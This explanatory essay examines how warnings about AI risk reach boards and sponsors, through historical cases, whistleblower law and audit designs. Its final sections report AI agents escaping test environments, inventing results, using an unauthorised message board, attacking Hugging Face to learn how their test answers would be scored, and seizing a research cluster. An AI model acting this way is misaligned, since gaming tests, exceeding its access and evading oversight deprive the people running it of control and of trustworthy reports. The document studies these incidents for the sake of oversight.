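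### The Szilard petition

A government that sponsored an AI project could see the project's records without a lawsuit. The United States government had that access to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but very little information left the project's chain of command. In 1943, Senator Harry Truman dropped an inquiry into one of its plants at the request of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Stimson and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, gave Truman his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, 13 days after he became president.

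Leo Szilard, a physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, drafted a petition to Truman that July. He and 69 colleagues asked the president not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless the United States had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. The final version was dated 17 July, the day after the first test explosion. It then went up through the project:

1. On 19 July, Szilard gave it to Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago work.
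2. On 24 July, Compton sent it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, one of Groves's senior officers.
3. On 25 July, Nichols sent it to Groves. The order to bomb Japan, which Groves had drafted, went out the same day.
4. On 1 August, Groves sent it to Stimson's office.

The petition went no further. Truman was still abroad after the Potsdam conference when the first bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August. In a 1946 memo, R. Gordon Arneson, an official in Stimson's department, explained that the office had seen no point in forwarding it because the proper authorities had already settled the question.

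Compton kept the petition for five days and Groves for seven, and this delay was enough to block it without anyone destroying or changing it. Compton also enclosed a poll of 150 Chicago scientists. The most popular option, with 46%, was a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. That phrase could mean a warning blast or an attack on a military target, so an official who already favoured bombing could read the poll as support.

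The petition probably wouldn't have changed Truman's mind. Stimson's advisers had considered similar arguments in June and rejected a demonstration. In May, Szilard had gone outside the project to see James Byrnes, soon to be Truman's secretary of state, but didn't persuade him. The Allies published surrender terms on 26 July, without mentioning the atomic bomb, and Japan did not accept them. The petition was also an opinion about how to use the bomb, a matter on which physicists had no special authority. Still, Truman decided without seeing that 70 of the project's own scientists objected to using the bomb unless those conditions were met.

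### Would a state AI project tell its sponsor more?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AI at least as capable as humans at every kind of thinking. The government would give leading AI companies long-term contracts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would take charge by 2027 or 2028. He thought start-ups could not keep such technology secure, and that a government chain of command would be safer than leaving decisions to a company's chief executive.

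A government sponsor could use its contracts to require access to test results, logs and staff. If officials had held those rights at OpenAI, they might have learned of the message board in May, when one of the company's teams did. Government funding could also reduce the pressure to release products on time, although a race against China might create similar pressure.

Critics have mostly raised concerns other than the flow of safety information. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival countries would respond to a US attempt to build a decisive weapon, and might sabotage the project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, argued in 2024 against having only one Western project, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. Both objections also bear on safety information, because fear of spies and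 saboteurs leads to secrecy, and a single project has no rival whose staff can tell the government that the project's claims are wrong.

Much of what governments learned in 2026 came from people whom a secret project would exclude or silence, such as Amazon's researchers, Hugging Face's staff and the OpenAI employees who talked to reporters. In a classified project, employees who spoke to a reporter could go to prison. California's law would be little help, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity.

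A single project would also recreate the problem Britain had with HS2 and Ajax, where the people who knew most had a stake in the work continuing. Officials inside the project might know a great deal, as Groves did, while the president and Congress learned only what those officials passed on.

The present system could lose some of its advantages even without a state project. Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI want their companies to keep future models for internal use. That might be safer in other ways, but outside researchers and customers could no longer find faults in the strongest models. Development would have much of the secrecy of a Manhattan Project, but the government would lack a sponsor's right to inspect the work. It would rely mainly on voluntary access and on summaries written by the companies.

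Governments can fund secret work without relying on a single organisation. In 1952 the United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore, partly to give Los Alamos competition, and scientists at the two laboratories came to review each other's designs. A sponsor of AI could fund two developers and have each test the other's models. Evaluators at one would have a strong reason to report that the other had allowed its model only one attempt at each question, but less reason to report a danger that both projects shared, since the sponsor might then stop both.

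## Do channels that go around managers work?

Few evaluators have a rival laboratory checking their employer's work, so if their team lead dismisses a doubt, they need another way to raise it. A bypass channel lets staff reach the board, the sponsor or a regulator without going through their managers.

In the example, the evaluator's warning had a 41% chance of getting past four people to the board committee. An email to the committee's chair skips all four, but the evaluator has to dare to send it, and the chair has to believe the warning before anything changes.

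### Ways around a manager

In the mildest kind of bypass, a leader asks for reports from people two levels down. The evaluator would write to the research executive, and the team lead would have no chance to edit the message. Because everyone at that level writes, sending a report doesn't amount to accusing one's boss of anything. But this skips only the team lead, so the research executive, the chair of the safety group and the chief executive must still pass the warning on.

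An anonymous hotline, often run by an outside firm, takes reports from anyone and usually passes them to the company's lawyers or compliance staff. Anonymity protects people who fear for their careers, but it makes their reports harder to check unless investigators can send questions back without learning who is answering.

Some companies let staff contact a director, and some arrange for directors to meet staff without executives present. These channels reach someone with the power to stop a release. But if the concern is about biological weapons, a director who knows little about them may still have to ask an executive whether it is sound, and the question can reveal who raised it.

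The last resort is to go outside the company, to a regulator or the press. This may be the only route left when the board itself is the problem, but it carries the greatest risk to the person who uses it and to the company's secrets.

### Von Braun's Monday Notes

The best-known system in which staff report directly to a leader two levels above them began at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which Wernher von Braun directed in the 1960s. Phillip Tompkins, a communication researcher who worked there as a consultant, described it in *Organizational Communication Imperatives* (1993). Every Monday, about two dozen laboratory heads and project managers sent von Braun a page on the past week's progress and problems. They chose what to include, and their bosses did not edit it. Von Braun wrote comments in the margins and sent copies of the whole set back to all the contributors.

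The replies showed people that someone had read their notes. Circulating the set let laboratory heads correct one another, which made it risky to hide a problem a colleague knew about. Many laboratory heads also began asking their own staff for notes on Fridays, so the channel reached further down than von Braun had planned.

Von Braun left Marshall in 1970. In Tompkins's account, later directors kept the weekly notes but replied less, and the notes became more formal and less frank. In 1986 the *Challenger* commission criticised Marshall's managers for keeping serious problems to themselves. Better notes might have drawn attention to the years of O-ring damage, but a weekly report could not have conveyed an argument that began and ended the night before the launch.

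The leader of an AI company could copy the system without spending much time on it. At three minutes a page, 24 notes take a little over an hour to read. Replying takes longer, so a busy leader will be tempted to drop the replies first.

### California's rules for AI staff

Von Braun's successors were free to let his system fade. California has made one kind of bypass channel compulsory through SB 53, the law that also requires AI developers to report some incidents to the state. Its protections for employees are in section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, which Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) reproduces. The evaluator could use them as follows:

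1. The evaluator must be a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A person who tests models for weapons risks almost certainly is.
2. The evaluator needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things: that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53.
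3. The evaluator may then tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The company may not punish the evaluator for this or use a contract to prevent it.
4. A large developer must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports. To use it, the evaluator needs only to believe in good faith that the danger or the violation exists.
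5. Every month, the company must tell the person who made the report how its investigation is going and what it has done.
6. At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors.
7. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person.

The last rule removes the company's duty to show the report to the accused executive, but it doesn't forbid the company from doing so.

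An employee who sues over retaliation must show that their report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees a good deal, because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

The timetable suits slow problems better than urgent ones. If the company shares reports with directors once every 91 days, the chance that it does so in the seven days the evaluator has before the release is 7 in 91, or about 8%. The first monthly update could arrive three weeks after the release. The law allows a company to move faster, and the evaluator can also tell a superior or the attorney general.

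### What the law leaves out

LawAI, a legal think tank, welcomes the new channel in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* but finds many gaps. The law does not cover contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models, or outside firms that run evaluations. It is also unclear how many employees the law covers. A broad reading might include everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophes.

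The threshold for catastrophic risk, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, is also hard to apply to a doubt about a test. The definition excludes cyberattacks that a person directs a model to carry out, however large. All employees can report breaches of the law itself, including a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, so someone who believes the company is about to publish an unreliable score may have a stronger case under that rule.

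LawAI also points out that good faith is enough to use the anonymous channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. The evaluator's only evidence is a few quick runs. If a court decided that those runs fell short of reasonable cause, an evaluator who was found out and punished would have no claim under section 1107.1, despite having used the channel properly.

The law does not explicitly bar a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, so a reporter could be found out. If three people worked on the single-attempt test, a detailed report about it narrows the search to those three. The law also doesn't say who must run the channel, so a company could give the job to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company.

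The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a large developer, but a lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more. Judges can also order a company to stop retaliating while a case continues, and they must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees.

### How Europe and Congress differ

The EU's AI Act relies on the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which since August 2026 has protected people who report breaches of the Act.

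| | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees | Employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders, and colleagues or relatives who could suffer for the report |
| Danger that breaks no rule | Catastrophic risks only | Only if the conduct defeats the purpose of an EU rule |
| Reply to the reporter | Monthly updates | Acknowledgement within seven days, feedback within three months |
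| Reports to directors | Quarterly | Not required |
| Going public | Not explicitly protected | Protected if the danger is imminent or earlier reports brought no action |

The EU directive protects more people than California's law and, in some circumstances, lets them go to the press, but California's law does more to inform the board. Although the directive focuses on breaches, it could still cover reports of inadequate testing, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them with up-to-date methods. A test that allows one attempt where attackers would make many could arguably be a breach. But OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London, so the directive probably covers only a small part of their technical staff.

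A bill before the US Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not anyone has broken a law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that federal employees have worked under this standard for decades and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. This standard would suit the evaluator better than California's threshold, and the bill would also cover contractors. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026. It was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

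### Do hotlines prevent harm?

The largest study of internal reporting systems is encouraging. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, covers more than a million reports from about a thousand US public companies, all customers of one hotline provider. An increase of one standard deviation in staff use of the system, a sizeable but ordinary difference between companies, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years.

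The study doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits, because the number of reports at each company wasn't randomly assigned. Good management could explain both results, since employees have more reason to report when managers fix problems, and customers have less reason to sue. The bias could also run the other way, since a badly run company has more misconduct to report, which would make hotlines look less useful than they are. And because every company in the study had a hotline, the comparison doesn't show what happens when a company installs one.

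Lawsuits are also a poor measure of the dangers that concern AI evaluators. Hotlines mostly receive complaints about matters such as harassment, theft and false accounting, over which victims or investors can sue soon afterwards. A model that makes a weapon easier to build might not lead to a lawsuit for years.

Still, the companies with more reports did better in this study, so directors should not assume that a quarter without reports is good news or that a quarter with 40 is a sign of trouble.

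### When a warning arrives and nobody acts

A bypass channel can deliver a warning to someone who ignores it. Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006) called this the "deaf effect" in *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*. In their experiment, people played an executive deciding whether to continue a software project after somebody reported it was in serious trouble. Those who found the reporter credible treated the warning as more relevant and were less willing to continue the project.

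In later experiments, Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (*Collaborative partner or opponent*, 2016) found that managers took a warning more seriously when they saw the messenger as a partner rather than an opponent. A manager can easily see someone who goes over their head as an opponent. The experiments were role-plays about software projects, and real executives have more at stake, which could make them either more careful or more defensive.

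Anonymous reports are especially hard to trust because the reader cannot tell whether the writer ran the test or only heard about it. In the invented example of the evaluator choosing between silence, a vague caveat and a plain warning, a signed warning carried a 20% risk to the evaluator's reputation and a 40% chance of a rerun. Suppose an anonymous warning cuts the risk to 5% but, because it is less persuasive, also cuts the chance of a rerun to 20%. The lower chance of a rerun could cancel out the benefit of a hotline.

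Without the hotline, the evaluator speaks plainly when the problem has more than a 42% chance of being real. With it, the evaluator sends an anonymous warning from 31% and a signed one only above 50%. If every level of doubt is equally likely, the share of doubts stated plainly rises from 58% to 69%. Yet the overall chance of a rerun stays at about 24%, because some evaluators who would have signed their warnings now send anonymous ones, which are less persuasive. If the company took anonymous warnings as seriously as signed ones, the chance of a rerun would rise to 34%.

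OpenAI may be an example of the deaf effect at the top. Five people told reporters for The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* that employees had worried about the company's security since before ChatGPT launched in 2022, and had taken their concerns to senior leaders and the board. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. Anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects. In August 2026, the month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of the sources.

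If the account is right, these warnings reached the directors, and a better channel would have added little. But the sources are anonymous, and they may not know what the board asked for in private. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working.

### The right to warn

AI employees first campaigned publicly in 2024 for channels that go around managers. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, had put nearly $2 million in shares at risk by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

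That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them, because those laws protect people who report crimes and many of the dangers they feared involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, tolerate open criticism, and create an anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also wanted protection for people who go public with confidential information after other routes have failed, but accepted that staff should first use an adequate internal process if one exists.

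California has since given some employees a version of the anonymous process, though without the independent organisation. The request to protect people who go public has made less progress. Companies legitimately object that an employee who decides alone that the internal process has failed could publish details that help a competitor or a criminal.

### What companies now promise

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, compares the whistleblowing policies of nine AI companies on 29 points, each scored from 0 to 10. Four companies did moderately well overall. The other five (xAI, Alibaba, Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai) scored 1.0 or less.

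| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Investigators can reply to anonymous reporters | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate channel for reports about executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Acknowledgement within seven days | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Feedback within three months | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Protection for going public as a last resort | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
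| Measures whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A zero may just mean that the institute found no evidence, so a company may do more than the table suggests. California's law also requires large developers to send monthly updates, even if their policies don't promise them. The most troubling result is in the last row, where none of the nine companies gave evidence that it regularly tracks how many reports it receives, how long they take to resolve, or whether the people who made them suffered afterwards. Without such tracking, a director would have little evidence of whether staff trust the hotline.

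A company's policies also reveal little about how it treats the people who use them. Meta was scored on its policies, but an arbitrator also barred a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her critical memoir, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a planned feature for erotic content in ChatGPT. The company cited sexual discrimination against a colleague, which Beiermeister denies, and said the dismissal was unrelated to the concerns she had raised.

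### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's policy faced its hardest test after the institute had finished collecting evidence. On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that the company's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began searching for the source of the leak. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that security staff asked three members of the company's safety teams, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. A week later, around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed all three.

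OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

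The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say OpenAI gave them no written explanation. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit investigating the Hugging Face attack, and says a manager told him he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to Forlini. Balesni says he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had been promoting an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He says he discussed it with a director and a senior executive, and had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

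Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem, so it is unclear what was.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can do valuable safety work and also break a rule about information, and a company investigating a real leak has reason to worry about messages that delete themselves. OpenAI said that Signal was not an approved app, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's safety committees, replies that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while the three worked on it. Outsiders cannot settle the question because OpenAI has not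 published its evidence.

Section 1107.1 would probably give them limited help. It protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority and certain people inside the company, and neither METR nor Redwood is any of these. Balesni's conversation with a senior executive might qualify if it concerned a specific danger the law covers. Even so, OpenAI would have to justify the dismissal only if he first showed that the conversation contributed to it.

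### The effect on colleagues

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. OpenAI's denial may not reassure them much. As Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* argues, a company that had punished people for speaking up would have strong reasons not to admit it. Staff would hear the same denial whether or not it was true, so they can learn little from it. In their letter, the three asked for a published rule on when employees may talk to outside experts. Such a rule would help more than a denial, because employees could check their own conduct against it.

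The evidence of fear comes mainly from the people OpenAI dismissed, and no survey has measured it. OpenAI had previously tolerated a good deal of open dissent. According to the letter, 394 of its employees signed a petition that summer to slow the development of the most advanced AI. People kept talking after the dismissals, and in November more than two dozen sources told Axios about fears inside OpenAI and Anthropic over unreleased models. Some may have gone to a reporter because they no longer trusted the official channels. If so, the dismissals would have moved warnings out of the company without reducing them, but this is impossible to check because the sources are anonymous.

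On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Sam Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). They also complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter did not mention the two employees who warned executives about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. Congress learned of that warning from a newspaper. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by advocates for AI whistleblowers, treats the dismissals as evidence that companies will share only what suits them.

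In mid-November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Employees can talk to them, but Apollo may not publish what it learns from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. This gives staff an approved route to outside experts, though a warning that only one employee can vouch for may not get beyond the assessor.

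### What bypass channels cost

Companies have good reasons to fear leaks. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A competitor or foreign government could learn a lot from a model's design, and an employee who describes a danger to an outsider may have to describe the design too. Reporting internally or to a regulator carries less of this risk than going to the press, so a company that makes those channels trustworthy also protects its secrets.

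A duty to answer each report should help here, though not with spies, who aren't seeking an answer. Someone who hears nothing for two months may reasonably conclude that the company has suppressed the report and call a journalist. A reasoned reply gives them less cause to do so, even if they disagree with it.

False alarms are harder to avoid, because a channel that encourages doubtful warnings will produce more mistaken ones. Suppose that, in the evaluator's calculation, a duty to answer raised the chance that a signed warning leads to a rerun from 40% to 60%. The evaluator would then speak plainly when the warning had at least a 27% chance of being right, instead of 42%. The weakest warnings would be wrong almost three times in four, and each rerun takes two weeks. A company may still want these warnings when the possible harm is very large, but it needs someone who can sort them quickly.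 A good answer also reduces repeat reports, since it may show the evaluator that another team has already run the test with ten attempts.

Managers lose some authority when their staff can go around them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, people put less effort into work that a superior may overrule. A team lead who keeps hearing about problems from the research executive may stop looking for them. Staff might also use the channel to reopen arguments they lost fairly. Answering each report doesn't solve this, and can make it worse if the reply overrules the team lead without asking for their side. If nobody is accused of wrongdoing, the company can ask the team lead to help write the answer, unless that would expose someone who reported anonymously.

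A company can also comply with a duty to answer by sending everybody the same empty reply. California's law requires the monthly update to cover the state of the investigation and any action taken, but it doesn't require reasons. The quarterly report to directors partly remedies this, because it has to include the company's responses as well as the original reports. If an evaluator reports a flaw in a weapons test and the company replies only that it is "reviewing the matter", a director can see both and ask about the flaw.

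## Can boards and sponsors get information that managers do not control?

Hotlines and other bypass channels work only if somebody decides to use them. If the evaluator in the example never mentions the trial runs, the board won't learn about them through any of these channels. Independent reviews and trigger rules depend less on one person's courage. Independent reviewers don't report to the leaders of the work they examine or depend on them for pay. A trigger rule sets out in advance which observations must be reported or must stop the work, whatever managers think at the time. A reviewer could rerun the weapons test with ten attempts, and a rule could require a rerun whenever extra attempts raise a score.

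Managers can still control both designs indirectly. They may choose and pay the reviewers, decide which records the reviewers see, edit their reports, or leave their findings unanswered. They may also write the trigger rule and change it when it becomes inconvenient.

### An audit team that answers to the board

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Jonas Schuett argued that directors need an independent ally inside the company, in the form of an internal audit team, which most large companies already use to check their finances and controls. He made the case at more length in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023).

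To keep the internal audit team independent, a committee of directors would appoint its head, set the head's pay and approve the budget. The auditors could ask for any document and speak to anyone. They would send their findings directly to the committee, and managers would have to respond to those findings. Schuett suggests that staff could also take complaints to the auditors. Because they work for the company, auditors can see confidential information that it might not show an outsider, and they are still available a week before a launch.

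Schuett also warns that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its quality depends on its staff. Capture is a particular danger because many heads of internal audit report their findings to the board but answer to the chief executive or finance chief on everyday matters.

Lack of expertise may be the greater problem. An auditor who checks whether evaluators followed the test plan would approve the single-attempt test, because the plan called for one attempt. HS2 Ltd's internal checkers made a similar mistake with cost estimates. An AI company's audit team would need at least a few people who could design a weapons test, and most of them would probably come from the teams they would audit.

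### NASA's independent engineers

In 2003 the *Columbia* accident investigators proposed a stronger check than an audit. NASA's shuttle managers were responsible for the programme's schedule and budget, but they could also waive its technical requirements. The investigators recommended giving that power to a separate engineering authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly, so programme managers could no longer classify a surprise such as foam loss as routine maintenance on their own.

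NASA created such an authority under its chief engineer, but later gave much of it to senior engineers at its field centres, who were closer to the programmes they were supposed to check.

NASA's decision in June 2006 on whether to launch the shuttle *Discovery* tested the reforms. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, formally recommended against launching because the fuel tank might still shed dangerous foam. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, approved the launch anyway. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle.

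*Discovery* returned safely, although one safe flight is weak evidence that the risk was low. Information flowed much better than in 1986, when the officials who approved *Challenger*'s launch did not know that its engineers objected, whereas Griffin knew who objected and why. But independent engineers could only make sure that he heard the warning, and he could still overrule them.

Their independence was also hard to preserve. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the programmes building NASA's new Moon rocket and capsule. It found that some people were helping to manage cost and schedule while also serving as technical authorities, who were supposed to be free of those pressures. Such double appointments are tempting because few engineers know a new rocket well enough to judge it, and AI companies would face the same temptation.

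### Auditing polluters in Gujarat

It is hard to tell how much difference internal audit and NASA's reforms made, because neither had a comparison group. Researchers studying pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat had one. Since 1996, certain highly polluting factories there have had to commission outside audits. An auditor measures a plant's air and water pollution three times a year and sends a yearly report to the state regulator. Under the original system, the plant chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported bad news could lose a customer.

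Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They randomly selected 233 of 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat, to switch to it. The details below come from J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*.

| | Old system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
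|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The plant | A common pool |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on accuracy | None | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |

Auditors in the new system knew that someone might repeat their readings, but not when.

The old system was almost useless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, when 59% actually did. They often reported readings just below the limit. According to Duflo and colleagues, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of all readings as legal.

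The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, a figure 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* also records. That would leave about 6% of readings wrongly reported as legal. The plants' emissions also fell modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that the difference appeared within six months and that the state used the more accurate information to enforce its laws.

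The researchers changed several things at once, so the headline results cannot show which change mattered most. The higher fee alone might have paid for more careful work. The regulator was convinced enough to issue guidelines in 2015 requiring random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

### Would the same reforms work for AI?

An auditor chosen and paid by the AI company it examines has a conflict of interest, because the company can replace an auditor who reports too many problems. Companies could instead pay into a common fund for audits, and a government office could assign each company an auditor.

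Random checks would need some changes for AI. If a checker repeats 20% of readings, an auditor who falsifies ten of them has an 89% chance of having at least one repeated (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>), which strongly deters habitual cheating. But if one weapons test out of 50 has a serious flaw, the checker has only a 20% chance of picking it. A second team should therefore repeat every test on which a release depends, plus a random sample of the rest.

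Accuracy is also harder to define for AI audits. In Gujarat, a checker could measure the same chimney again and compare the two readings, but two honest evaluators can get quite different scores from the same AI model if one gives it better instructions or more attempts. The higher score is usually closer to what the model can do, so a company could at least reward auditors for finding abilities that its own staff had missed. Rewarding accuracy about whether a model might act against its developer's wishes would be much harder, since nobody knows the right answer.

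Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, many auditors and a regulator with the power to punish polluters. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and few organisations can examine them. An auditor assigned at random might understand hacking but not biology. Even an honest audit might change little if no authority could act on it. A government sponsor would be in a stronger position than a regulator because it could make funding depend on the results.

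### METR's look inside four companies

METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, has done some of the most ambitious outside reviews of AI companies. It began with a review of a report Anthropic had written on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might carry out sabotage (METR, 2025). METR judged the evidence reasonably complete, but thought the claim that the model could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks was too imprecise about which tasks it covered. METR acknowledged that its methods would not work against a company that tried to game the review.

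METR had much more access for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how the companies used those models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a test environment or inventing results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

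A director could learn things from METR's review that no internal report would contain, such as whether other companies' agents misbehaved in similar ways. But the four companies took part voluntarily, and none had to act on the findings. One of them was OpenAI, where a team saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet in the same month. METR's report could have helped that team's managers see why this mattered, though no published account mentions anyone making the connection.

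### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI invited two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published 91 pages on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explained the terms in detail:

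- **Questions:** OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI had asked for one of the seven, on whether the test itself had contributed.
- **Dates:** OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the records that the investigators read were from 7 July or later.
- **Payment:** METR accepted no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records.
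- **Publication:** OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public.

The investigators' scope excluded several questions a board would probably want answered, including how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and how well the company had investigated itself. It also excluded 13 to 19 July, when agents gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that OpenAI itself has published little about that week.

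The investigators still found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI would score their test answers. Many people had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers, but they had already worked out how to produce them. OpenAI also improved the investigators' access when they asked. The investigators started with about 285 records of individual agents, and after they pointed out the gaps in a draft, OpenAI invited them back and supplied about 1,300.

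OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* blamed the attack on "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Cotra, an outsider who had studied the records, wrote separately that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". A director who read only the company's report would not have known about Cotra's alarm. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that the report contains almost none of the models' own reasoning, which the outside investigators quoted.

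In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, critics doubted that the investigation should be called independent. One objected that OpenAI could redact the findings and refuse to invite the investigators next time. Another thought the investigators should have withdrawn or protested when they learned that the agents' coordination had begun before the period they could properly examine. Others replied that the investigation was limited but much better than having only OpenAI's account.

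The investigators raised some of these problems themselves. They could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They had far more material than they could read, so they used AI agents to analyse most of it, and found that those agents made mistakes. The analysis relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken a small part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

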